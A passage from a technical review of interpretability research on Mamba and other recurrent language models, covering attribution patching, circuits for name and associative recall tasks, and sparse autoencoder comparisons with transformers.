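Nothing in the algorithm is specific to attention, so only the choice of nodes has to change for Mamba. Its weakness is its linear approximation. On a small transformer, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the scores and the effects of real patches ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the scores were about twice as large as the effects. They recommend using EAP to discard most edges, then testing the rest by patching.

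EAP makes a worse error where the metric is flat. Suppose the metric rises one-for-one with an activation $a$ until $a$ reaches 1.2, then stays constant. The clean value is 2 and the corrupted value is 0, so patching lowers the metric by 1.2. But the gradient at $a = 2$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) solves this with EAP-IG (integrated gradients), which averages the gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. At the five points 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, the gradients are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average, 0.6, multiplied by the change of −2 gives the correct −1.2.

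Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use the same idea but apply the patches themselves by degrees. In each run, every layer reads

$$z^{j}(\lambda) = z^{j} - \lambda \sum_{i<j}\left(u^{i} - u^{i}_{\text{corrupted}}\right)$$

where the sum includes the embedding and $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1 in five to ten steps. (Their printed formula has the wrong sign on the corrupted output.) They then average the gradients.

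They also stop summing the scores over token positions, so each edge has a separate score at every token, for a total of 24,500 scores on a 20-token prompt. These scores can show that one layer uses another's output at the third name but not at the verb. All these versions depend on a suitable corrupted prompt, which, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out, has to line up with the clean one.

### The circuit and its gaps

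Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used a binary search to look for the smallest set of top-scoring edges that kept accuracy at 85 per cent or more. They then pruned the version without positions further with ACDC (automated circuit discovery), which works backwards from the output and tests each edge with a real patch. For this step they split each layer into its convolution filter positions, its recurrence and its gate path. The resulting circuit reached 88 per cent accuracy on new prompts and a normalised logit difference of 0.84. It also reproduced the shift in layer 39.

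Accuracy rose because most of the edges that ACDC removed had been lowering it. Removing them made the circuit better at the task but a less complete description of the model. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) aims for a complete explanation instead, so it keeps relevant edges even if they harm performance.

The per-position graph is dense around layer 39, although Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call the graphs sparse. It keeps 184 of the 195 possible connections to layer 39 from the 39 earlier layers at the five name positions. Layer 39 appears to read a name representation to which nearly every earlier layer has added something. The graph confirms that layer 39 is important but doesn't show what any of these connections contribute.

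Some of the edges also seem to do very little. The graph includes connections from layer 39 to later layers at positions other than the last, but when the team removed all of them by hand, accuracy fell only from 85.2 to 83.8 per cent. EAP can also omit components that matter. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on the same task in a transformer, attribution patching discards S-inhibition heads when the target circuit is very small. These heads help the model ignore the repeated name. If Mamba has a component with this role, a small EAP graph could leave it out.

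The experiments show where the names go, but they don't explain the central step of the task, which is how the model detects that a name has appeared twice and suppresses it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso list two open questions: how mixing works before layer 39, and how later layers turn layer 39's output into an answer. They describe the exchange of name information among layers 28 and 31 to 34 as a complex circuit but do not interpret it. They studied one task in one model, using single-token names.

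### Paths through a gated recurrent layer

For small transformers, researchers can go further and read a circuit from the weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, did this for models with attention but no MLPs, leaving out normalisation. Let $n_i$ be a column vector with a 1 at the place of token $i$ in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, $W_E$ the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. With one layer and one head, the model is a sum of paths:

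$$\text{logits}_t = W_U W_E\, n_t + \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\; W_U W_O W_V W_E\, n_i$$

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction. In the second term, the product $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ is the output-value circuit, which gives the effect of a source token on every possible next token. The query-key circuit, $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$, determines the attention weight $a_{t,i}$ by scoring every pair of tokens. Both circuits are fixed tables computable without running the model, although with a vocabulary of 50,000 each table has 2.5 billion entries. If the attention weights are fixed at their values from one run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

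The same expansion works for a gated recurrent layer. Take one head with a single decay $\alpha_j$ per token, as in Mamba-2, and leave out the convolution, the activation functions, normalisation and the bypass. With $g_t$ for the output gate, the recurrence unrolls into

$$\text{logits}_t = W_U W_E\, n_t + \sum_{i \le t} \Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{t} \alpha_j\Big)\left(n_t^\top W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E\, n_i\right) W_U W_O\, \mathrm{diag}(g_t)\, W_V W_E\, n_i$$

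*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) likewise treats a Mamba-2 block as linear attention with a gate on each term. Compared with the transformer, some parts are unchanged and others now depend on the prompt:

| Part of the path | Attention head | Gated recurrent head |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | Fixed | Fixed |
| Match between current token and source | Fixed table, followed by a softmax over all sources | Fixed table, used directly as a weight |
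| Survival of the source's write | No such term | Depends on every token after the source |
| Effect of the source on the next token | Fixed table | Depends on the current token, through the gate |

Elhage and colleagues noticed that an attention head without a gate that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because attention to "keep" can vary in strength but always adds the same mixture of "mind" and "bay". A gated head can separate the two if one channel carries "mind" and has an open gate after "in", while another carries "bay" and has an open gate after "at". The output-value table is then a sum of fixed pieces, one per channel, and the current token sets the weight of each.

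In this one-layer model, the gate depends only on the current token, so researchers could tabulate it too. For 50,000 tokens and 2,048 channels, that takes about 100 million entries. Decay is also manageable, and in Mamba it has a convenient form. Because each decay is the exponential of a step size times a constant, the implicit attention weight in channel $e$ is

$$\tilde a_{t,i,e} = \Delta_{i,e}\; C_t \cdot \Big(\exp\big(A_e \textstyle\sum_{j=i+1}^{t} \Delta_{j,e}\big) \odot B_i\Big)$$

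The tokens after the source, up to and including the current one, affect how much of it survives in a channel only through the sum of their step sizes.

The convolution makes such tables impractical. It comes before the layer computes $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$, each of which, as *Ophiology or how the Mamba architecture works* by Ensign, Paulo and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explains, depends on all the channels. In mamba-370m, a step size therefore depends on three neighbouring tokens, and a table for every combination would need more than 100 trillion rows. For a full Mamba channel, the contribution to the logits is

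$$\sum_{i \le t} \sum_{r=0}^{3} \underbrace{g_{t,e}\; \tilde a_{t,i,e}\; \sigma_{i,e}}_{\text{from the current run}}\; \underbrace{w_{e,r}\,(W_U o_e)(p_e^\top W_E)}_{\text{fixed}}\; n_{i-r}$$

where $p_e$ and $o_e$ are the channel's input and output weights, $w_{e,r}$ is its convolution filter and $\sigma_{i,e}$ is the sigmoid inside SiLU. With the three run-dependent factors held fixed, the logits are again linear in the tokens. In the transformer, the query-key circuit then explains the numbers that were held fixed. Here a full account would also need circuits for the gate, the step size and the activation.

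Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, show what the mathematics looks like when these complications are absent. They removed the gates, decays and activations from a one-layer Mamba but kept a convolution over two tokens. With $\xi_i$ for the pair made up of token $i-1$ and token $i$, the model's output is

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} G_{vv}\, \xi_i\, \xi_i^\top G_{kq}\, \xi_t$$

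The matrices $G_{kq}$ and $G_{vv}$ are the query-key and output-value circuits, now defined on pairs of tokens. When the team trained this model to look up values by their keys, the large entries of both matrices were in the blocks they had predicted. The derivation does not extend to the gates they removed.

In a two-layer transformer, the first layer can influence the second through the second layer's queries, keys or values. In Mamba, it can also act through the gate and the step size. An expansion that holds all of these fixed except the values shows only the value route. Suppose layer 15 marks a repeated name, and the mark makes layer 39 take a larger step and forget the earlier copy. The expansion would include the smaller weight on that copy but would not trace that weight to layer 15.

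### MambaCoders and a "hunger" feature

Researchers can trace circuits between learned features instead of whole layers or single channels. In transformers, they often do this with transcoders. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to predict a component's output from its input through a few active features. The component is usually an MLP. *DifFRACT* (2026) explains that the connection between two such features along a path of MLPs is a product of their weights that doesn't change with the prompt, but attention still has to be held fixed for each prompt.

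The blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* adapts this method to Mamba. Because Mamba has no MLP, each MambaCoder learns to predict the output of an entire Mamba block from the residual vector at the same position. This is harder than predicting an MLP's output, since the block's output also depends on earlier tokens, which the MambaCoder doesn't receive. The post's author acknowledges that the features mix information from the current position and earlier tokens, but considers the problem minor because most information has moved between tokens before the last layer. The post gives no figure for how accurately the MambaCoders predict the blocks' output. Transformer studies such as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) add an explicit error term for whatever the transcoder misses.

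To trace a feature back to an earlier token, the method treats each channel as a small attention head and uses its implicit attention weight. If $f$ is the direction that activates the feature, the contribution of token $s$ through channel $e$ should be

$$g_{t,e}\; \tilde a_{t,s,e}\; x_{s,e}\; (f \cdot o_e)$$

The derivation in the post uses entry $e$ of $f$ in place of $f \cdot o_e$, which skips the block's final projection. It also multiplies each write by the decay at its own token, although a write only starts to decay at the next token. In Mamba, a large step size produces both a strong write and a small decay factor, so the extra factor would shrink the contributions of the tokens that the layer writes most strongly.

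The post treats the convolution and the gate as scaling factors, each equal to the value after the operation divided by the value before it. It calls this a crude approximation that holds when the recurrence does most of the token mixing. The approximation would fail for layer 39 of mamba-370m, where the convolution copies each name to the next position. A scaling factor would attribute the name's information to the comma or "and" that follows it.

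The post's worked example uses a four-layer Mamba trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Given "I'm so", the model predicts words such as "excited". When a sentence about eating toast for breakfast comes first, it predicts "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 becomes strongly active at the last token. Artificially activating this feature on the short prompt changed the top prediction from "excited" to "hungry". Doing the same in four sample stories turned the plot towards food or cooking. The tracing method then connected the feature to channel 920 in layer 0, and through that channel to the word "eat".

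The interventions show that feature 3498 influences the prediction, but this is only the second half of the circuit that the post describes as causally verified. The only evidence for the first half, the path from "eat" through channel 920 to the feature, is the attribution formula. A direct test would block the contribution of "eat" in channel 920 and check whether the feature still becomes active.

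## Associative recall: similar scores from different mechanisms

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso traced one task in one pretrained model, so their circuit can't show whether another architecture would solve the task in the same way. Associative recall makes that comparison possible, because it is simple enough for researchers to train small models of many architectures on it from scratch. A prompt lists keys, each followed by its value, and then repeats one of the keys. The model has to output the matching value:

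$$\text{K 7 M 3 P 9 R 1 M} \;\rightarrow\; 3$$

The pairs change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to find the answer in the context. In a harder version, multi-query associative recall, the model has to retrieve several values in one prompt.

### How a transformer does it

Transformers solve the task by induction, which takes two steps in two different layers:

1. In the first layer, an attention head at each position copies information from the previous token. The position of the 3 now also holds the information that M came before it.
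2. In the second layer, a head at the final M looks for a position whose previous token was M. It finds the 3 and copies it to the output.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer of ordinary attention is not enough because the input vectors for 3 and for the second M have nothing in common that a head could match. A single layer can work if its keys already include the previous token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) tested such "smeared" keys, which amount to a convolution over two tokens. With them, a one-layer transformer showed the abrupt change in training that accompanies induction, while an ordinary one-layer transformer did not.

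### Seven architectures on the same task

*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared a transformer with six alternatives: Mamba, DeltaNet, H3 (an early SSM), Hyena and BaseConv (both built on convolutions), and Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention. The main models had two layers. Each prompt contained 32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and ended with one query. The team varied the width from 16 to 256 and tuned the learning rate for every architecture.

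To find where a model connects a key with its value, they used activation patching: they replaced the relevant key in the prompt, then restored the original residual vector at one position on entry to the second layer. If restoring the value's position repairs the answer, the first layer has already attached the key to the value, as in induction. If only the query's position works, the first layer has done the whole job. If the key's own position works, the first layer has done nothing and the second does it all. These are the probabilities of the correct answer, in per cent, at width 256:

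| Architecture | Intact prompt | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

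The transformer and Based solve the task by induction. Mamba and DeltaNet score nearly as high, but they find the answer in their first layer alone, a mechanism Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. H3 and BaseConv barely learned the task, so there was no mechanism to locate.

Single-layer models confirmed the split. One-layer Mamba reached 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 91 per cent for the two-layer version, while the one-layer transformer and Based models failed. But the mechanism can vary within an architecture. In a Mamba of width 32, restoring the key's position recovered 70.9 of the original 74.4 per cent, so that model performed the recall in its second layer.

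### Induction inside one Mamba layer

"Direct retrieval" means only that recall happens within one layer, so Arora and colleagues tested Mamba's short convolution separately. They trained Mamba models with filters covering four, three, two or one tokens, and with no convolution. Performance collapsed when the filter shrank from two tokens to one and so no longer reached the previous token.

They then restored the output of the convolution at single positions. In nine of the ten trained models that performed well enough to examine, the first layer's convolution carried information about a key to the position of the next key. In the example, information about M reaches the position of P, where the four-token filter also covers the 3. The recurrence can then store M and 3 together and retrieve the 3 when M appears again. The tenth model moved information about the key to the position of its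 value, as a transformer does, but in the second layer.

Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction, with the convolution making the association and the SSM only retrieving it. This use of the term is a little looser than their first definition, which was based on storage at the value. The patches show that information about the key passes through the next key's position, but not in what form the recurrence stores it.

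Koren and colleagues studied recall in a simplified one-layer Mamba whose convolution covers two tokens. The layer builds the write vector from the earlier token, so the state stores each value under the key that preceded it. The state looks random, but multiplying it by matrices computed from the model's weights turns it into a readable table of the prompt's key-value pairs. The model recalled almost perfectly, but it failed completely without the convolution.

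In this model, the key and value must be paired at the value's position, because a two-token filter at the next key no longer covers the first key. Mamba's usual four-token filter allows pairing at either position, so where a researcher should look for the association depends on the filter's width.

Koren and colleagues also derive how much such a state can hold. For $N_f$ pairs, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a stream of width $d$ and $N$ state entries per channel, the probability of correct recall with one query is about

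$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{N d}{N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,024 tokens, 16 state entries and a width of 58, the formula gives 95 per cent for 16 pairs and 75 per cent for 32. The full Mamba, with its gates and activations, followed the same curve once the team had adjusted a constant to fit.

### Whether Mamba needs the convolution

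Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, dispute that Mamba depends on its convolution. On multi-query recall, their one-layer Mamba scored 99 per cent with the convolution and 98 per cent without it. Mamba succeeded only within a narrow range of learning rates, so a coarse search can make a badly trained model look incapable. Adding a convolution to one-layer attention raised its accuracy from 2 to 99 per cent, so they agree that a convolution can supply the association. They did not patch the Mamba that lacked a convolution, so their study does not establish how it pairs keys with values.

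Arora and colleagues had also tuned learning rates, though on the single-query task. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) tested the objection on very small one-layer models, each with 1,024 numbers in its state and 32 pairs to recall. At a shared learning rate, the convolution raised accuracy from 0.52 to 0.98 in Gated DeltaNet and from 0.15 to 0.59 in Mamba-2. After tuning, Gated DeltaNet reached 0.87 without the convolution and 0.999 with it. Mamba-2 without the convolution never got above 0.17.

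Tuning removes most of the difference in one architecture and almost none in the other. But Boesch and Wee tried only three learning rates for the models without convolution, so they could easily have missed a narrow range that works. Their Mamba-2 was also a plain reimplementation that trained less well than the official code, which reached 0.87 on the same task. Mamba relied on the convolution in Arora and colleagues' experiments, and the convolution makes recall easier to learn. Researchers still dispute whether the recurrence could do the pairing alone.

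### A tree-shaped version

In ordinary associative recall, the value always comes straight after its key, which suits a short convolution. In language, related words can be any distance apart, like "Anna" and "soup" in "Anna ordered the soup and Ben the rice". Arora and colleagues therefore built associative treecall, in which a random grammar generates each text. A grammar rule produces up to five symbols, the last of which is the "parent" of the others. The model receives a symbol as a query and has to output its parent.

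Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. The mechanisms were broadly the same as before. Restoring the value's position worked best in the transformer, Based and BaseConv, while restoring the key's or query's position worked best in the other architectures.

This time, Mamba still learned the task without its convolution, though less well. At width 256 it scored 93.4 per cent, ahead of the intact Based at 92.2. Restoring the value's position now repaired most of the damage. This version of Mamba had learned induction across two layers, as a transformer does.

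Scores on this task overstate how well a model retrieves answers, because the grammar makes some answers more likely than others and the model can memorise them. A one-layer transformer, which can't perform induction, reached 75 per cent accuracy. With a fifth of the possible query–answer pairs kept out of training, the two-layer transformer scored 96 per cent on familiar pairs but only 68 per cent on new ones. The patching results are more informative than these scores because they measure the effect of restoring the key's information.

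### Gather and aggregate heads in pretrained models

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for retrieval mechanisms in pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They started with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which SSMs do worse than their general knowledge would suggest. The model answers with a letter, so it must know the right answer and find the letter beside it in the prompt.

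Two kinds of head do this together. A gather head condenses a segment, such as "B. Access Point", into the segment's last token, usually a line break. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt reads these summaries and selects the relevant one. The same pair of heads helps look up an entry, such as "scallops:84", in a list.

To isolate them, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of each model until MMLU accuracy suddenly collapsed, then put back the last layer removed. In the final two layers of this shortened model, they switched off everything except a few critical heads. In Falcon-Mamba, they kept four of the 8,192 channels in each layer instead. The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent, where guessing scores 25:

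| Shortened model | Kept in the last two layers | Both kinds active | Gather off | Aggregate off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 1 gather head, 1 aggregate head | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B (Mamba-2) | 1 gather head, 2 aggregate heads | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B (Mamba) | 4 gather channels, 4 aggregate channels | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

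Accuracy on tests of knowledge hardly changed. Llama's performance collapsed so completely partly because the team had already removed the alternatives. In the full model, with a list of 20 pairs to look up, switching off the gather head lowered accuracy from 85.6 to 76 per cent, and switching off the aggregate head lowered it to 62 per cent.

The SSMs' heads perform the same functions less precisely. In maps of their token-to-token weights, gather heads include tokens from outside the segment, and aggregate heads spread weight onto the summary token's neighbours. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the compressed state, which makes it difficult for the weights to change sharply from one token to the next.

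SSMs also seem to spread retrieval over more heads. Disabling the 20 heads that mattered most for retrieval cut the full Llama's MMLU accuracy from 68.1 to 38.1 per cent, but Llamba's only from 60.7 to 59.0. Bick and colleagues take this as evidence of many weak, overlapping heads. The method may account for part of the difference, because it ranks heads by removing them one at a time. If heads can replace each other, removing any one of them has little effect, and the ranking may miss the group that matters.

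### How much of the gap lies in a few heads

If retrieval depends on a few heads, replacing those heads should close much of the gap between SSMs and transformers. Bick and colleagues tested this on a version of Llamba whose layers they had each trained separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama. It scored 64 per cent on knowledge, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 per cent on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67. They then swapped in Llama's layers one at a time, without further training. Most swaps left the MMLU score unchanged or lowered it, but swapping in layer 17, which contains two strong aggregate heads, raised it to 50 per cent. Swapping in only one of those heads gave 44 per cent, and swapping in both gave 50.

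Two heads closed half of the gap on this test. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) built a new model around such heads. They kept the 10 most important of a smaller Llama's 512 attention heads, replaced the others with recurrent ones, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original. The hybrid reached 95 per cent of the original's average score on retrieval-heavy tests, compared with 49 per cent when they kept no attention heads.

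This supports the view that the gap is a specific weakness in retrieval. It also means that benchmark comparisons depend on the test's format. Disabling 20 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a science test, from 54.9 to 47.3 per cent when the test scored full answers, and from 84.3 to 49.3 per cent in a chat version of the same questions.

### Reusing a circuit from another architecture

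Mamba has an association step inside the layer, at a different token from the one in the transformer's induction circuit. A researcher who sees a small Mamba score nearly as well as a transformer might look for the association where that circuit places it, in the residual vector at the value. Patching that vector would have no effect in most of Arora and colleagues' models, so the researcher might conclude that Mamba has no association step.

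Patching only the recurrent state would produce another error. The state would start to matter at the next key, so the recurrence would appear to have made the association, when it had only stored the convolution's output. Arora and colleagues missed the convolution in a similar way in their first experiment, because they patched only between layers. To avoid these errors, researchers need separate hooks before the convolution, after it and on the state.

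Toy models are well suited to finding which mechanisms an architecture can learn, because researchers know the correct algorithm, can train hundreds of models, and can remove a component before training to see what the model learns without it. A failure is weaker evidence, because it can result from the training data rather than the architecture. Boesch and Wee's two-layer recurrent models scored at chance when they had to recall four pairs across a stretch of distracting tokens, but the same Gated DeltaNet architecture reached a perfect score in some runs when the training data varied the distance between the pairs and the query.

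Toy models can't show which mechanism a pretrained model uses. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, the mechanism changed with the task, the presence of a convolution and sometimes the width. Bick and colleagues cite the difference between toy and pretrained models to explain why they find one mechanism in both architectures while Arora and colleagues find two. The two settings agree in part, since the convolution in layer 39 of the pretrained mamba-370m also moves names one token forward.

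The evidence from pretrained models also has gaps. Llamba was trained to imitate Llama, and its gather and aggregate heads sit in the same layers as Llama's, so it is poor evidence that SSMs develop this mechanism independently. Falcon-Mamba is better evidence because it was not trained on Llama's outputs. But switching off one of its channels removes both the convolution and the recurrence in that channel, so the test does not separate their effects. Many segments are longer than the four tokens a convolution covers, so the recurrence probably does part of the gathering. Patching the two operations separately in those eight channels would test this.

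## Sparse autoencoders for the residual stream and for the recurrent state

Attention heads and Mamba channels are hard to compare directly because neither has an exact counterpart in the other architecture. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide units that don't depend on the architecture. An SAE learns a dictionary of features, each a direction in activation space, and reconstructs activations from a few of them. Researchers have trained SAEs on the residual streams of Mamba, RWKV and hybrids, but they had to change the shape of the dictionary entries to apply the method to the recurrent state.

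### The same equations for any residual vector

For a residual vector $z$, the standard SAE, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sets it out, is

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, z + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $f$ has one entry per feature, and there are many more features than entries in $z$. The function $\sigma$ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A feature fires at a token when its entry in $f$ is above zero, and it then adds its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ to the reconstruction $\hat z$. Training typically minimises

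$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises feature activations, so most features are zero for any one token. A TopK SAE omits the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $f$.

These equations don't depend on how a layer produced $z$. Attention and recurrent layers both add a vector to the residual stream, so the method applies to Mamba unchanged. Like the lenses, it misses information that is in a layer's state but not yet in the residual stream.

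Researchers can download trained SAEs for hybrids. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven models, four of them from the hybrid Qwen3.5 family, with 2 to 35 billion parameters. Every layer has its own SAEs, whether it uses attention or Gated DeltaNet. Each SAE has 32,768 to 131,072 features, of which 50 or 100 can be active at a time. In one demonstration, the Qwen Team suppressed a feature for Chinese text to stop a Qwen3 model from slipping into Chinese in an English answer. Qwen3 is a transformer, so the demonstration doesn't show how well such steering works in a hybrid.

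### Matching features between Mamba and Pythia

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used SAEs to ask whether Mamba-130M and the transformer Pythia-160M learn the same features. The two models suit a comparison because they share a tokenizer, a training text and a stream width of 768. The team trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of both models, then matched the features in three steps:

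1. Run both models on the same million tokens and record how strongly every feature fires at each token.
2. For each Pythia feature, calculate the correlation between its activations and those of every feature in every Mamba layer.
3. Keep the highest correlation.

With nearly 590,000 Mamba features to choose from, the best match will look fairly good even by chance. The team therefore repeated the search with random features that fired equally rarely. They also matched Pythia with a second Pythia from another training run, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia. The averages below come from the final version of the paper, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025):

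| Where the match for a Pythia feature comes from | Average best correlation, small models | Average at 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Below 0.2 | – |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |
| Another Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| New SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 | 0.878 |

Even two sets of SAEs trained on one model match imperfectly, so SAE training accounts for much of the gap between Mamba's score and a perfect one. In the small models, replacing the second Pythia with Mamba lowered the average score by only 0.044. For more than 60 per cent of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the second Pythia. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth. The averages depend on the text. On OpenWebText, which the 2024 preprint used, Mamba scored 0.74 and the second Pythia 0.76.

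A small RWKV model was less similar to Pythia. The average best correlation was 0.61 for Pythia's features matched to RWKV's, and 0.49 in the other direction. Without a second RWKV from another training run, we cannot tell how much of this difference comes from the architecture.

Average correlations are high partly because many features are simple. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, and these features usually fire on a single word, letter or punctuation mark. A feature for the word "in" may reflect little more than the embedding of that word, which any language model needs. Correlations fell as features became more complex, and most features with correlations below 0.2 had no clear meaning. The results show that the two residual streams contain similar information, but not that the layers compute it in the same way.

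A low correlation is also hard to interpret, because two features can represent the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that only one of the architectures had.

### Induction, one token later

The same team examined how Mamba-130M performs induction, in which the model sees A followed by B, later sees A again, and predicts B. They used path patching, a version of activation patching in which a change can spread only along chosen routes. The replacement values came from prompts with a different token in place of B.

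Patching the recurrent state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10, whether the two A's were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Patching any other layer's state changed it by no more than about 2. Patching the input to layer 17's recurrence at the token after B alone lowered the logit by 9 to 17, while patching it at A, at B or at either of the two positions after that token had almost no effect. Patching either A or B before the convolution also had a large effect.

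In this layer, the convolution therefore combines A and B at the token after B, and the recurrence stores them from there. In a transformer, information about A joins B at B's own position. Wang and colleagues call Mamba's version "off by one". Ensign and Garriga-Alonso saw the same shift for names in mamba-370m, and Arora and colleagues saw it in small models trained on associative recall. The shift is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, since it appears in different models and tasks, but none of these studies explains why it develops. The shift also shows that two models can have largely matching features and still combine them at different positions.

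### A later comparison with unequal dictionaries

Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They recorded only whether a feature fired, not how strongly, and measured the overlap between two features with the Jaccard similarity:

$$J = \frac{\text{tokens at which both features fire}}{\text{tokens at which at least one of them fires}}$$

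A Mamba feature counted as aligned if its best match in Pythia had a $J$ above 0.35. By this standard, 12,285 of 12,288 features (99.98 per cent) were aligned.

The overlap itself is much less impressive, since the best match for any feature had a $J$ of only 0.41. If two features each fire at 100 tokens, a $J$ of 0.41 means that they share about 58 of them, and 0.35 means about 52. Nagaraj and colleagues chose their threshold after seeing that the scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41, and they had no random baseline. Features that fire often can reach similar scores by chance. For example, two unrelated features that each fire at half of all tokens have an expected $J$ of 0.33. No pair came close to 1, which is surprising given how many single-token features matched almost perfectly in the earlier study.

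The two dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. The larger Pythia dictionary gives each Mamba feature more candidate matches, which raises its best match score. The smaller Mamba dictionary may force unrelated patterns into one feature, which could explain why one Mamba feature in the study fires on timestamps in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12". Its closest match in Pythia fires only on line breaks after timestamps.

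Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba merges such patterns because its state has limited room. They argue that a small dictionary would merge patterns more randomly, but acknowledge that this argument is qualitative and that SAEs of equal size are needed to settle the question. The example also comes from just one pair of features.

### Crosscoders

Instead of training two dictionaries and matching them afterwards, researchers can train a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models at once. With $A$ and $B$ for the models, each feature has an activation calculated from both residual vectors and a separate output direction for each model:

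$$f = \sigma\left(\tfrac12\left(W^A z^A + W^B z^B\right) + b\right), \qquad \hat z^A = D^A f, \qquad \hat z^B = D^B f$$

If a feature's vector is long in $D^A$ and close to zero in $D^B$, the feature appears to belong to model $A$ alone. Jiralerspong and Bricken found in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) that training favours shared features, so they reserved part of the dictionary for each model. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Steering with these features changed the models' answers accordingly.

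Both models in that pair are transformers. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. The crosscoder accounts for about 87 per cent of the variance in activations. Neither study includes a recurrent model, although the equations would apply unchanged to Mamba and Pythia.

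Telling real differences from false ones would be harder. Wang and colleagues warn that a crosscoder may list one concept as two features if the models respond to it with different strengths. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) likewise notes that many features flagged as specific to one model turn out to be shared concepts. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's tests on artificial data, reserving features for each model found more of the real differences but usually produced more false ones too. A crosscoder trained on two Pythia models would show how many false differences to expect when the architecture is the same.

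### Why a write needs a different kind of feature

All of these dictionaries describe vectors in the residual stream. In Gated DeltaNet, a token writes a matrix to the state, $\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$, which is 128 × 128 in Qwen3.5-0.8B. A residual feature is a vector, so it can't replace this matrix. Researchers can add the feature to the layer's input instead, but this changes the layer's keys, values, queries and gates together, so it doesn't test a single write.

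Researchers can train an ordinary SAE on the state by flattening its 16,384 entries into one vector. Each write to the state, $v_t k_t^\top$, is a rank-one matrix because all its rows are multiples of $k_t$. A feature learned from the flattened state can be any matrix of the same shape, so it may not have this structure and may mix parts of many writes.

Young's WriteSAE gives every dictionary entry the shape of a write. Entry $i$ is the matrix $v_i w_i^\top$, where $v_i$ takes the place of the value and $w_i$ takes the place of the key. Such an entry needs 256 numbers instead of 16,384. With $M$ for the average state, the reconstruction is

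$$S_t \approx M + \sum_{i \in \text{top } 32} a_i\, v_i w_i^\top$$

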